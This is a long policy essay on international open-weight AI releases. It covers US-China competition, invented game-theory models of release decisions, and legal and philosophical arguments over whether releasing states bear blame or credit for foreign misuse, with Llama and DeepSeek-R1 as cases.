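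The two chairmen asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power and to have government agencies use their products, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In 19 months, the Select Committee had moved from concentrating on export controls to asking for a rival American supply of open-weight models. So far these are only requests. The administration was considering a different response, a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. It hoped the rule would discourage that use without angering industry or Beijing.

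Foreign competition can also make companies less open. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) says that leading American developers keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, in which competitors train their own models on another model's outputs. If so, Chinese copying has discouraged some of the American releases that Chinese open models would otherwise have encouraged.

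### Two invented games

Imagine two countries, A and B, that must each decide whether to allow one release without knowing what the other will do. The games and their numbers are invented. A release earns 5 points for the country that allows it and does 4 points of harm to each of the two countries.

In the first game the harms add up, perhaps because the two models help with different crimes. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

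| Harms add up | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, +1 |
| A releases | +1, −4 | −3, −3 |

A does better by releasing, whether or not B does. If B holds back, A gets +1 instead of 0, and if B releases, A gets −3 instead of −4. The same is true for B, so both release and end at −3, although both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Both governments would gain from an agreement to hold back, but each would gain still more by breaking it while the other kept it.

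In the second game the models are substitutes, so once one is public the other adds no harm.

| Models are substitutes | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, +1 |
| A releases | +1, −4 | +1, +1 |

Releasing is again the best choice for each country, but now both end at +1 and have no reason to negotiate. A third country that releases nothing ends at −4, which leaves the three countries 2 worse off in total. The game leaves out benefits abroad. If free models were worth 6 to the third country, it would end at +2 and want the releases to continue.

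Now suppose a release earns only 3 and the models are still substitutes.

| Substitutes, gain of 3 | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A releases | −1, −4 | −1, −1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A holds back too, because it prefers 0 to −1. If A expects B to release, A will suffer the harm anyway, so it releases and gets −1 instead of −4. Both holding back and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes, though both countries prefer the first. Because releasing gives A −1 whatever B does, while holding back gives it either 0 or −4, A should release if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that B will. Modest mistrust could therefore lead two governments to release even though both would rather hold back together.

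If the gain from a release were 3 and the harms from both releases added up, each country would hold back whatever the other did. A country that believes a rival will publish an equivalent model can therefore release one it would otherwise have withheld.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) obtain a similar result for the speed of AI development in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to improve their AI, and both risk a disaster whenever the stronger firm's AI gets ahead of safety work. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leading firm waits for safety work to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

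Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. A country can't hide that it has published weights, so its rival would notice at once if it broke a promise not to publish. But a country can't withdraw a model it has published, whereas a firm that has raced ahead can pause until safety work catches up. The disaster in the paper's model also ends both firms' profits, which gives them a strong reason to avoid it. Countries that release AI models have a weaker reason if the harm falls mostly elsewhere.

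### The most optimistic developer decides

The governments in these games know exactly what a release will do, but real developers have to estimate it, and some will be too optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

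Suppose that publishing a certain model would do the world net harm of 1. Several developers could publish it, and each makes its own estimate of the effect. The estimates are right on average, but they vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer publishes if its own estimate is above zero. With these invented numbers, a release becomes more likely as the number of developers grows:

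| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

All of these developers want to do good, and most of them correctly judge that the model should stay private. But whether it is released depends only on the most optimistic developer and on whether that developer's government would stop the release.

The table assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same evidence, extra developers add less risk, because they mostly reach the same conclusion. Public tests, such as the one UK AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3 before its weights came out, may help by giving developers shared evidence, though a flawed test could mislead them all at once.

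Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, for example by acting only if most of the others would. Someone who alone favours publication should suspect that their estimate of its value is too high. This advice is harder to apply to AI companies, because they often keep models closed to sell access. OpenAI's choice to keep its best model closed is therefore weak evidence that it thinks publishing the model would be dangerous.

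Having many developers who could release a model helps when the release would be beneficial. If the true value in the example were +1, a single developer would wrongly hold back 16 per cent of the time, but five would all hold back only about once in 10,000 cases. If any one government can veto a release, the risk is instead that a beneficial release will be blocked, because the most pessimistic government decides.

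### Why restraint needs every capable country

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why some kinds of protection, which he called weakest-link goods, depend on whoever contributes least. In his example, each citizen of an imaginary low-lying island builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest wall. Scott Barrett applied the idea to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), using smallpox eradication as an example. As long as the disease survived in one country, it could spread again to the others.

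Keeping a capability out of public hands works the same way, since one published model makes it available to everyone. The benefits of openness follow the opposite rule, which Hirshleifer called "best shot," because the best single contribution determines what everybody gets. A clinic in Dhaka needs only one good model, whichever country publishes it. One permissive country can therefore supply the benefits of open weights to the whole world, along with harms that no cautious country can prevent on its own.

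An agreement on the most capable models would need relatively few countries. Hedlin, in the article discussed below, cites a count in which the United States produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, China 35, and France and Britain one each. The agreement could start with the United States and China, far fewer governments than smallpox eradication needed. But training costs fall, so more countries will eventually be able to build a model as capable as today's best. A two-country agreement would therefore give defenders more time, but it would not keep a capability private permanently.

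Smallpox was also an easier problem because no country gained by letting the disease survive, so rich countries mainly had to help poor ones that lacked money and staff. But a country that publishes model weights while others hold back can gain users and influence. The other countries would have to make restraint worth more to it than those gains, or persuade it that the harm at home would outweigh them.

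### Competing with a rival's models

If restraint by one country achieves little, a government might try to replace a rival's open models with safer ones of its own. Hedlin (2026) argues for this in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. In Hedlin's view, closed models can't replace Chinese open ones because users want low prices, local control and the freedom to adapt a model. Hedlin thinks the United States is well placed to supply a safer open alternative, since it leads in safety research and hosts an estimated 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity. Under Hedlin's proposal, the US government would promise tens of billions of dollars in advance and pay developers only when they delivered open models that met set standards of performance and safety.

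Others make the argument more out of concern for influence than for safety. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* contends that restricting American releases would move the world towards Chinese models without slowing China, and that the country whose models others build on will collect the profits and set the standards. American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. A schedule would help developers, who can't plan around the occasional American releases they get now.

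The opposite conclusion is that more open models, even safer ones, speed the spread of dangerous capabilities. Either conclusion can be right, depending on how many new users the safer model attracts. Suppose, for example, that 100 organisations use a Chinese model and each causes one unit of harm. Forty of them switch to an American model that halves the harm each causes. If the American model also attracts 30 organisations that used no open model before, total harm falls from 100 to 95, but if it attracts 50, total harm rises to 105. The safer model reduces total harm only if it attracts fewer than 40 new organisations.

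This arithmetic treats all users alike, but criminals are unlikely to switch to a model because it is safer. They can still get the Chinese model and will use whichever helps them more. Displacement can therefore reduce harms to honest users, such as censored answers or an agent that follows a stranger's instructions. It does much less to reduce the risks of hacking and biological weapons, which Hedlin wants American developers to address with stronger safeguards. A safer model could help reduce those risks if other developers copied its methods. Hedlin suggests sharing them with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

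American releases may also strengthen the Chinese models they are meant to displace. Chinese developers can study and build on American weights, as DeepSeek did when it trained Llama to reason like its own model. Hedlin also proposes that closed laboratories sell American open developers the right to train on their models' answers. That would probably improve American open models quickly, but it would let anyone download something close to the best closed model sooner.

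There is little evidence that displacement works. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attracted more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, so users will take up a strong American model. Yet six months after its release, 70 per cent of new derivatives were based on Chinese models. One release did not reverse the trend, though advocates of a regular schedule could argue that this is why releases need to be regular.

Displacement also requires the rival to keep publishing its models. Beijing may reportedly limit foreign access to its best models, and Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, sees this as an opening for American ones. If China stops publishing, an American open model would fill a gap instead of displacing a Chinese model. Supporters of the release could no longer argue that users would otherwise turn to Chinese models, so they would have to justify it by the value of open models themselves.

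China and the United States both promote their models in poorer countries. China is setting up an international AI organisation, WAICO, which mainly offers its members access to models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that the United States has announced a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to help people abroad adopt American AI. Neither government uses its programme to ask developers at home to limit what they release.

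### What the United States and China are discussing

The United States and China have endorsed at least one joint statement on open models. On 23 July 2026, they and 19 other members of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, backed open-source AI built with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The statement encourages openness and does not limit what a country may release.

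Chinese and US teams then discussed AI in trade consultations shortly before President Xi's state visit to Washington in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After the visit, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) does not mention open weights. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

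Bessent said before the November talks that the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. A developer could respond to a warning by switching off a hosted model, but once a model's weights are published, a warning could only help defenders prepare, so it would be most useful before the release.

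Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has announced any commitment on publishing weights.

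The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the US-China dialogue on AI should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. This would suit open-weight models, because a government can do little about a model after its weights are published. Hedlin thinks the two countries could agree on such requirements more easily if both had leading open models, since their promises would then be comparable. If the United States had no such models, its proposal might look like an attempt to cripple Chinese industry. But the United States would first have to release more open models, which are the kind the agreement is meant to make safer.

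Shared tests before release could help most where each government would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, as in the game with a gain of 3. They would help less where both governments gain from releasing and most of the harm falls on third countries, which are not part of a dialogue between Washington and Beijing.

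## Whether the releasing country deserves credit or blame

Suppose a thief in one country uses a model from a second country to rob a bank in a third. The bank's customers will blame the thief, and some may also blame the government that let the developer publish the model. To show that the government is to blame, they have to establish that it could have prevented the release and foreseen the harm, that the release contributed to the harm, and that nothing justified allowing it. Defenders of the government usually reply that a company chose to publish, that the thief acted freely, that other models would have worked just as well, or that publication is a right.

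### The company chose to publish

Governments seldom publish weights themselves. Meta decided to release Llama and DeepSeek decided to release R1, so critics can usually blame the US or Chinese government only for failing to stop them. States have been held liable for such failures before. In 1862 a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, a warship for the Confederate side in the American Civil War. The American minister in London warned the British government about the ship, but it sailed before officials acted and went on to capture or destroy more than 60 merchant ships. Although the government had not built or operated the *Alabama*, an arbitration tribunal in 1872 ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by it and similar ships.

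Britain had argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient, according to a commentary on cross-border harm by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body that drafts rules for states. On that reasoning, a government can't excuse a harmful release just by pointing out that its law allowed it. But Britain had a recognised duty to stay neutral, whereas no treaty obliges a state to control model weights. The warning also concerned one ship with one customer, and anyone in the world may use openly released weights.

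Doing nothing is also harder to excuse when a government could easily have intervened. Officials in Beijing could probably have stopped DeepSeek with an instruction, whereas Washington would have needed a new law, and courts willing to uphold it, to stop an American developer. Singapore's government can't claim that it merely allowed the release of SEA-LION, because it paid for the model.

### What governments could foresee

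By July 2024 the US government had described how foreign armies might use American models. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of NTIA's report on open weights, listed combat simulation, signal jamming and strategic decision-making among the possible uses, and noted that some foreign actors were already experimenting. Chinese researchers explored or proposed using Llama for all three that year. NTIA also described the added risk as unknown, and set it against benefits such as closer ties with allies and developing countries.

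Llama 2 had come out a year before that warning. The International Law Commission does not hold states responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but it judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a state that underestimates a danger may still be at fault. Governments can now less easily claim ignorance. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, which discusses the misuse of open-weight models at length.

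Mostly, officials can foresee that somebody will misuse a popular model, but not who or how. If ten million people download a model and one in a million would use it for a serious crime (invented figures), the government should expect about ten crimes, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. Governments can predict harm from cars and kitchen knives in the same way, but few people blame them for permitting those. Foreseeable harm obliges a government to have good reasons for a release, which it may well have.

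### The foreign user acted freely

Lawyers have long argued about when a later person's act relieves an earlier person of responsibility. In the influential *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that it does so when the later act is "free, deliberate, and informed". Britain's highest court relied on this idea in 2007 when it ruled that a man who supplied heroin had not caused the user's death, because the user had chosen to inject it. By the same rule, a thief who downloads a model and uses it to rob a bank is the only cause of the bank's loss.

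*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a study of English criminal cases, argues that this rule fits many court decisions badly. It prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that the more a person's behaviour is to be expected, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, even if the person acts voluntarily. In one case, a woman threw acid over her former lover, who lived in constant pain until he obtained euthanasia in Belgium. He freely chose to die after long thought, but almost entirely because of the attack. On Feinberg's view she caused his death, although the jury convicted her only of a lesser offence.

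When a government releases model weights, it is highly expectable that some user will commit a crime such as theft with them, which counts against the government under Feinberg's approach. But publishing the weights gives nobody a reason to steal. The thief's own motives explain almost everything about the theft except the choice of tool, and for Feinberg that makes the act more fully the thief's own. The releasing country would keep some responsibility for the theft, but far less than the woman had for her victim's death.

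English law also limits the kinds of harm a person answers for. In the *Hughes* case, an unlicensed and uninsured driver was driving carefully when another driver, high on heroin, swerved into his path and died. The Supreme Court decided that the unlicensed driver had not caused the death, because nothing was wrong with how he drove. *Novus Actus and Beyond* draws from this the general principle that people answer for the kinds of risk that make their conduct wrong. So if a government should have restricted a model because of its hacking skills, the government answers for thefts those skills made possible, but not for every call-centre job the model replaces.

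### Complicity

A government may share the blame for a wrong even if the thief's free choice makes the thief its only cause in law. Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin give the fullest account of how in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They distinguish people who commit a wrong together from those who contribute to somebody else's. Bank robbers who share a plan are all principals, including the getaway driver. A person who helps without joining the plan is complicit, and a person whose silence makes no difference to the robbery is neither a principal nor complicit. A releasing country has no part in the thief's plan, so it is complicit at most.

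In a later summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) grade contributions to a wrong by how close they are to it and how easily they can be reversed, among other things. A government's permission is far from the theft, because a company and a criminal each make a decision in between, but no one can reverse it once the model is released.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an outline of the book's argument, gives their formula for how much blame a contributor deserves:

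blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on how freely it acted and how much it knew. B is the badness of the main wrong, C is the size of the contribution, and S is how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. As an invented example, suppose a government scores 0.5 for R and 0.02 for C, and the wrong has a badness of 100. If the government did not want the harm, S is zero and its blame is 1. If it hoped foreigners would suffer and S is 20, its blame is 11. Nobody can measure these quantities, but under the formula a government can be somewhat to blame for a harm it did not want, and much more to blame if it wanted the harm.

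### Publication is a right

The United States could argue that its constitution protects publication. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to share an encryption program, challenged American export controls, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether code is speech. According to one article in Lawfare, the court's reasons for sometimes protecting source code don't extend to weights, because people use source code to express ideas to each other and weights only instruct a machine. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written by lawyers who disagreed about whether a Californian safety bill was good policy, argues that the free-speech objection to the bill was weak.

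Even if weights are speech, the constitution protects the publisher only from its own government. It does not settle what that government owes people abroad, and under international law a state can't use its own law to excuse breaking an obligation to another state. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects the right to share information across borders, but it allows restrictions that are necessary to protect national security or the rights of others.

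A better justification is that the release does more good than harm. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice. For example, an aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord to keep other people from starving. They add that the lesser evil is still an evil and the agency should not pretend otherwise. A government could likewise be right to allow a release and still owe something to the people it harms, such as early warning, help with repairs or money. Under the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), a state with a valid excuse may similarly still have to compensate for material loss.

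### Whether credit follows the same rules

The arguments that reduce a country's blame for harms also reduce its credit for benefits, and a government can't consistently apply them only to the harms. If the releasing country is less to blame for the theft because the thief chose freely to commit it, then the countries whose models AI Singapore's engineers adapted deserve less credit for SEA-LION, because those engineers also chose freely to build it and gathered the Khmer and Burmese text. Likewise, if a release did little harm because attackers had substitutes, it did little good for users who had the same substitutes.

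However, people do judge unintended harms and benefits differently. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme was going to harm the environment, 82 per cent of participants said the chairman harmed it intentionally, but when it was going to help, only 23 per cent said the chairman helped it intentionally.

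One defence of this asymmetry is that praise and blame depend on a person's concern for others. The chairman should have cared about the harm, so his indifference is a fault, but nobody earns praise for a benefit they did not care about. By this reasoning, a government that permits open weights only to gain influence would deserve blame for foreseeable harm abroad and little praise for the good. Others hold that the duty not to harm strangers is stronger than any duty to help them. *Novus Actus and Beyond* supports the legal rule on foresight with the related argument that a bad result someone can foresee is a reason not to act, so it is fair to hold them responsible for it. The benefits and harms also differ in consent, since GoTo chose to use Gemma but a bank's customers never agree to a theft.

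These are reasons for treating harms and benefits differently when judging the government's conduct. They don't change the sum of gains and losses, in which a dollar gained by a clinic in Dhaka counts as much as a dollar lost by another clinic. A government can therefore improve the world without deserving praise for it.

Intended effects are easier to credit. Lawyers say that "intended consequences are never too remote", and *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends this on the ground that someone who aims at a result and succeeds has made their own luck. A government that allowed a release to help speakers of neglected languages could claim credit for that result even if it came about in a surprising way. But a government that says it considered the gains to foreigners, as China's does when it presents its models as a gift to developing countries, can hardly claim that it never thought of their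 losses.

### Other models were available

Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, which treats a release as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. When two countries publish equivalent models and a thief needs only one, neither release counts as a cause under this test, even though the theft would not have happened if both countries had withheld their models.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a way round this, the NESS test. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each release passes, because either one would have been enough together with the thief's skill and the bank's weak defences. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the test with a mathematical definition of cause that also yields a degree of responsibility.

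Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* sets a cause's degree of responsibility at 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one of the winner's remaining votes became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, the responsibility of each voter who backed the winner is 1. For the two equivalent models, only the other country's release would have to change, so k is 1 and each country's responsibility is 1/2.

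The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a group, also gives each country half. It considers every order in which the countries could have released their models and averages what each one adds. Whichever goes first adds all the harm, and the other adds none. The two methods agree for substitutes but not when the harm requires both models:

| Situation | "But for" test | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value |
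|---|---|---|---|
| One release, no substitute | Full | 1 | 1 |
| Two releases, either enough | None for either | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three releases, any one enough | None for any | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Two releases, both needed | Full for both | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Chockler and Halpern's numbers need not add up to 1, because they measure how much the harm depended on each country's choice. The Shapley value always divides the whole harm, so it is more natural for splitting a bill. It also works when the models enable different amounts of harm. If one country's model enables 10 units of harm and another's enables only 6 of the same 10, the shares are 7 and 3. The "but for" test assigns 4 to the first country and nothing to the second, which leaves 6 unassigned.

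Countries seldom release equivalent models at the same time. Suppose misuse of one country's model causes 10 units of harm a month, and the monthly total stays the same after another country releases an exact substitute six months later. The first country alone is responsible for the first 60 units, and the two countries split responsibility for the rest.

| Period | Total harm | First country's share | Second country's share |
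|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Months 7–12 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Whole year | 120 | 90 | 30 |

If the second country would have published anyway, then under the "but for" test the first country is responsible for 60 and the second for none, and again nobody is responsible for the harm of the last six months. If the second country published only because the first had, the first release led to all 120. The first country could then reply that its rival made a free choice, just as a thief does.

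The shares also depend on which model the attacker used. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Billy's responsibility is zero, and Suzy's is 1/2 because his rock would have broken the bottle if hers had not. By that reasoning, a country has no responsibility for the theft if the attacker never used its model, however similar that model was to the one used. Investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, so the evidence often supports nothing more precise than equal shares.

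Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the responsibility it could have expected to bear, given what it knew when it acted. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a release will lead to serious harm, and a 70 per cent chance that attackers would have an equivalent foreign model. Its responsibility for the harm would be 1/2 if they had such a model and 1 if they did not. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.4 × (0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1), or 0.26, even if it is lucky and no harm occurs.

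*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which people judged members of a group who had counted triangles together. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility predicted the judgements better than a simple "but for" test did. This shows that the measure resembles ordinary thinking about small groups, but such thinking may be a poor guide to fairness between states. Chockler and Halpern say their measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives an agent had. It would give President Truman a share of responsibility for the deaths at Hiroshima, but could not show whether the bombing was wrong.

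Dividing responsibility into shares has another odd result. If 20 countries published equivalent models, each would answer for 5 per cent of the harm, and a country's share would shrink each time another country did the same, even though its own conduct had not changed. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* instead describe states as sharing responsibility for an "indivisible injury". The victim can then pursue any of the states, and how they divide the cost among themselves is a separate matter.

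### What international law requires

No international court has ruled on the release of model weights, so lawyers have to reason from older cases. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, held Canada responsible for damage to crops and trees in Washington State caused by fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice did not establish who laid the mines, but found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned ships. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

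Under both rules, a state can be responsible for something it did not do itself, but the *Corfu Channel* rule fits servers better than files. If China knew that thieves were running attacks from a data centre in Shanghai, it would be letting them use its territory in the court's sense. But if someone in Lagos commits a crime there with a file downloaded from China, the crime takes place on Nigerian territory.

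The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on cross-border harm, which build on *Trail Smelter*, require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm from hazardous activities on its territory, or at least to minimise the risk. The duty is one of effort, so a careful state is not at fault if harm happens anyway. Even a small chance of disaster can count as a significant risk, so the risk that open weights help someone make biological weapons could qualify. But the articles cover only harm that comes from an activity's "physical consequences". They cover a stockpile of weapons because it might explode, but not because someone might decide to fire the weapons. Nearly all the known harms from open weights depend on someone's decision about how to use them. The articles also leave out harm from economic policy, so they would not cover lost sales or costly dependence.

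The articles are not a treaty, and as of July 2015 the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them.

A separate set of articles from 2001 covers states that help other states break the law. Nolte and Aust quote Article 16, which makes the helper responsible if it knew the circumstances and if the act would have been unlawful had the helper committed it. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the official commentary also requires that the helper intended the wrongful act and that its help contributed significantly, though the help need not have been essential. A state therefore can't avoid responsibility merely by showing that its partner had substitutes for the help. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in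 International Law* would also hold responsible a state that should have known the circumstances. They would still not cover help to an ordinary criminal, since the rule concerns wrongs by states and other international bodies.

Timing creates a further difficulty. According to a United Nations collection of rulings, the International Court of Justice held in the *Genocide* case of 2007 that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but that the state breaches the duty only if genocide occurs. A comparable duty for weights would be useful only if it began before the release. The same collection contrasts *Trail Smelter*, where the breach lasted as long as the fumes did, with a duty to keep information from being published, which has no purpose once the information is out. A court could order a smelter to stop, but after a release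 of weights it could award little except compensation.

The court's advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025 comes closest to a rule about permissive policy. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes its finding that a state may commit a wrong by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, including by granting exploration licences or subsidies. If several states are responsible for the same wrong, the injured state may pursue each of them, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. The opinion isn't binding, and it rests on environmental duties that have no counterpart for AI. But it weakens the argument that a state can't be at fault for what its companies lawfully do.

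### Arms exports and carbon accounts

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 gives a more direct test for exports that someone may misuse. A government must refuse to export arms if it knows that they would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise it must assess the risk of serious abuse, consider ways to reduce it, and refuse if the remaining risk is overriding. The treaty makes no exception for arms that the buyer could get elsewhere. China has joined it, while the United States signed but never ratified it. The treaty covers only conventional weapons, so it doesn't apply to model weights.

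The treaty's two tests would give nearly opposite answers if applied to weights by analogy. An exporter of rifles assesses one buyer, but a releasing government would have to assess everyone with an internet connection. It would almost never know that a particular user was planning a war crime, so the knowledge test would block hardly any releases. Some user of a capable model is almost certain to do serious harm, so the risk test could block a great many, depending on what officials counted as overriding.

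Carbon accounts deal with harm that passes through several countries. Suppose a German factory burns Norwegian gas to make a machine for a customer in Kenya. The national accounts that governments report to the UN assign the emissions to Germany, where the factory burned the gas. Consumption-based accounts assign them to Kenya, and extraction-based accounts assign them to Norway. Applied to a harmful use of a Chinese model, the first method would blame the country where the attacker ran the model, the second would blame the country that enjoyed the proceeds, and the third would blame China. Fossil-fuel producers long benefited from the first method, but IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* reads the 2025 opinion as a warning to them too.

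Carbon emissions are easier to account for than the effects of open-weight models. Norway knows how much gas it sells, and each tonne burns only once. According to the American Society of International Law, the court accepted that science can determine each state's total contribution to emissions. It called the causal link to particular damage more tenuous than for local pollution, but not impossible to establish. Nobody can count the copies of Llama, let alone the harmful uses. A second tonne of emissions also does about as much damage as the first, while releasing a second model equivalent to an existing one may add no harm.

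### Llama's military use

The case against the United States over Llama is weak on most points. In 2023 it had no rule that would have stopped Meta from releasing Llama, and if ChatBIT came from the leaked copy of the first Llama, a rule against open publication would not have stopped the leak. NTIA's warning makes it harder to argue that the United States could not have foreseen the risks of later Llama models. But nobody has identified a victim of ChatBIT, and Pomfret and Pang's account suggests that Llama contributed little to Chinese military power.

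Article 16 would not apply either. The US government itself gave the Chinese army no help and did not share its aims. A state may also lawfully do research on jamming radar, as the United States does, so there was no wrongful act to assist. The policing research in Yueqing is more troubling, because closer surveillance could violate residents' rights, but there is no evidence that the police used it. The fairest criticism of the US government is that it accepted a risk to people abroad without knowing how large it was.

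### DeepSeek-R1

China's government could have stopped the release of R1. If it failed to consider the model's risks beforehand, it would have no excuse under the standard of the informed observer. As with Llama, though, nobody has traced a serious crime to the release. Nvidia's shareholders lost a great deal of money when R1 came out, but losing out to a competitor's cheaper product does not normally give anyone a claim.

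The Chinese government is more clearly responsible for censorship. When R1 avoids a subject because Chinese rules require it, the government can't say that this was the company's choice. Users abroad can remove the censorship by training the model further, but most won't know that they need to.

DeepSeek deserves more credit than the Chinese government for R1's benefits, since it would very likely have published the model without official encouragement. The government mostly just allowed the release. The United States can claim a little credit too, because DeepSeek built two of R1's smaller versions on Meta's Llama. But users who wanted R1's reasoning in a smaller model could use a version built on Qwen instead. Meta's contribution was therefore what Lepora and Goodin call potentially essential, meaning that people would have needed it only if the alternative had been missing.

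R1 also influenced OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. If China claims credit for what people gained from gpt-oss, it must also accept some blame for any harm the model does. China deserves neither credit nor blame if OpenAI's free choice to publish means that China isn't responsible for the results.

### A country that only hosts foreign models

Suppose a data centre in Kenya sells access to Kimi K3. Kenya did not publish the model and could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing it, so it is not responsible for the release. But Kenya's police and courts can inspect the host's records and have it close an account, and China lost that kind of control on the day of publication.

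Moynihan (2016) gives examples of states that faced legal questions over how others used their territory, including those that let the forces invading Iraq in 2003 cross their airspace. The International Law Commission likewise places the duty of prevention on the state where an activity takes place, which would be Kenya for a model hosted there. If Korean investigators told the Kenyan government that a customer was using the data centre to rob banks, and officials ignored the message for a month, Kenya would have known about a particular wrong and had an easy way to stop it. It would be more to blame than China for thefts during that month, even if the thief could have moved to a host in another country.

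Kenya would also deserve some credit for what the data centre makes possible. A clinic in Nairobi can't run Kimi K3 on its own computers, so China's release is of little use to the clinic until someone nearby hosts the model.
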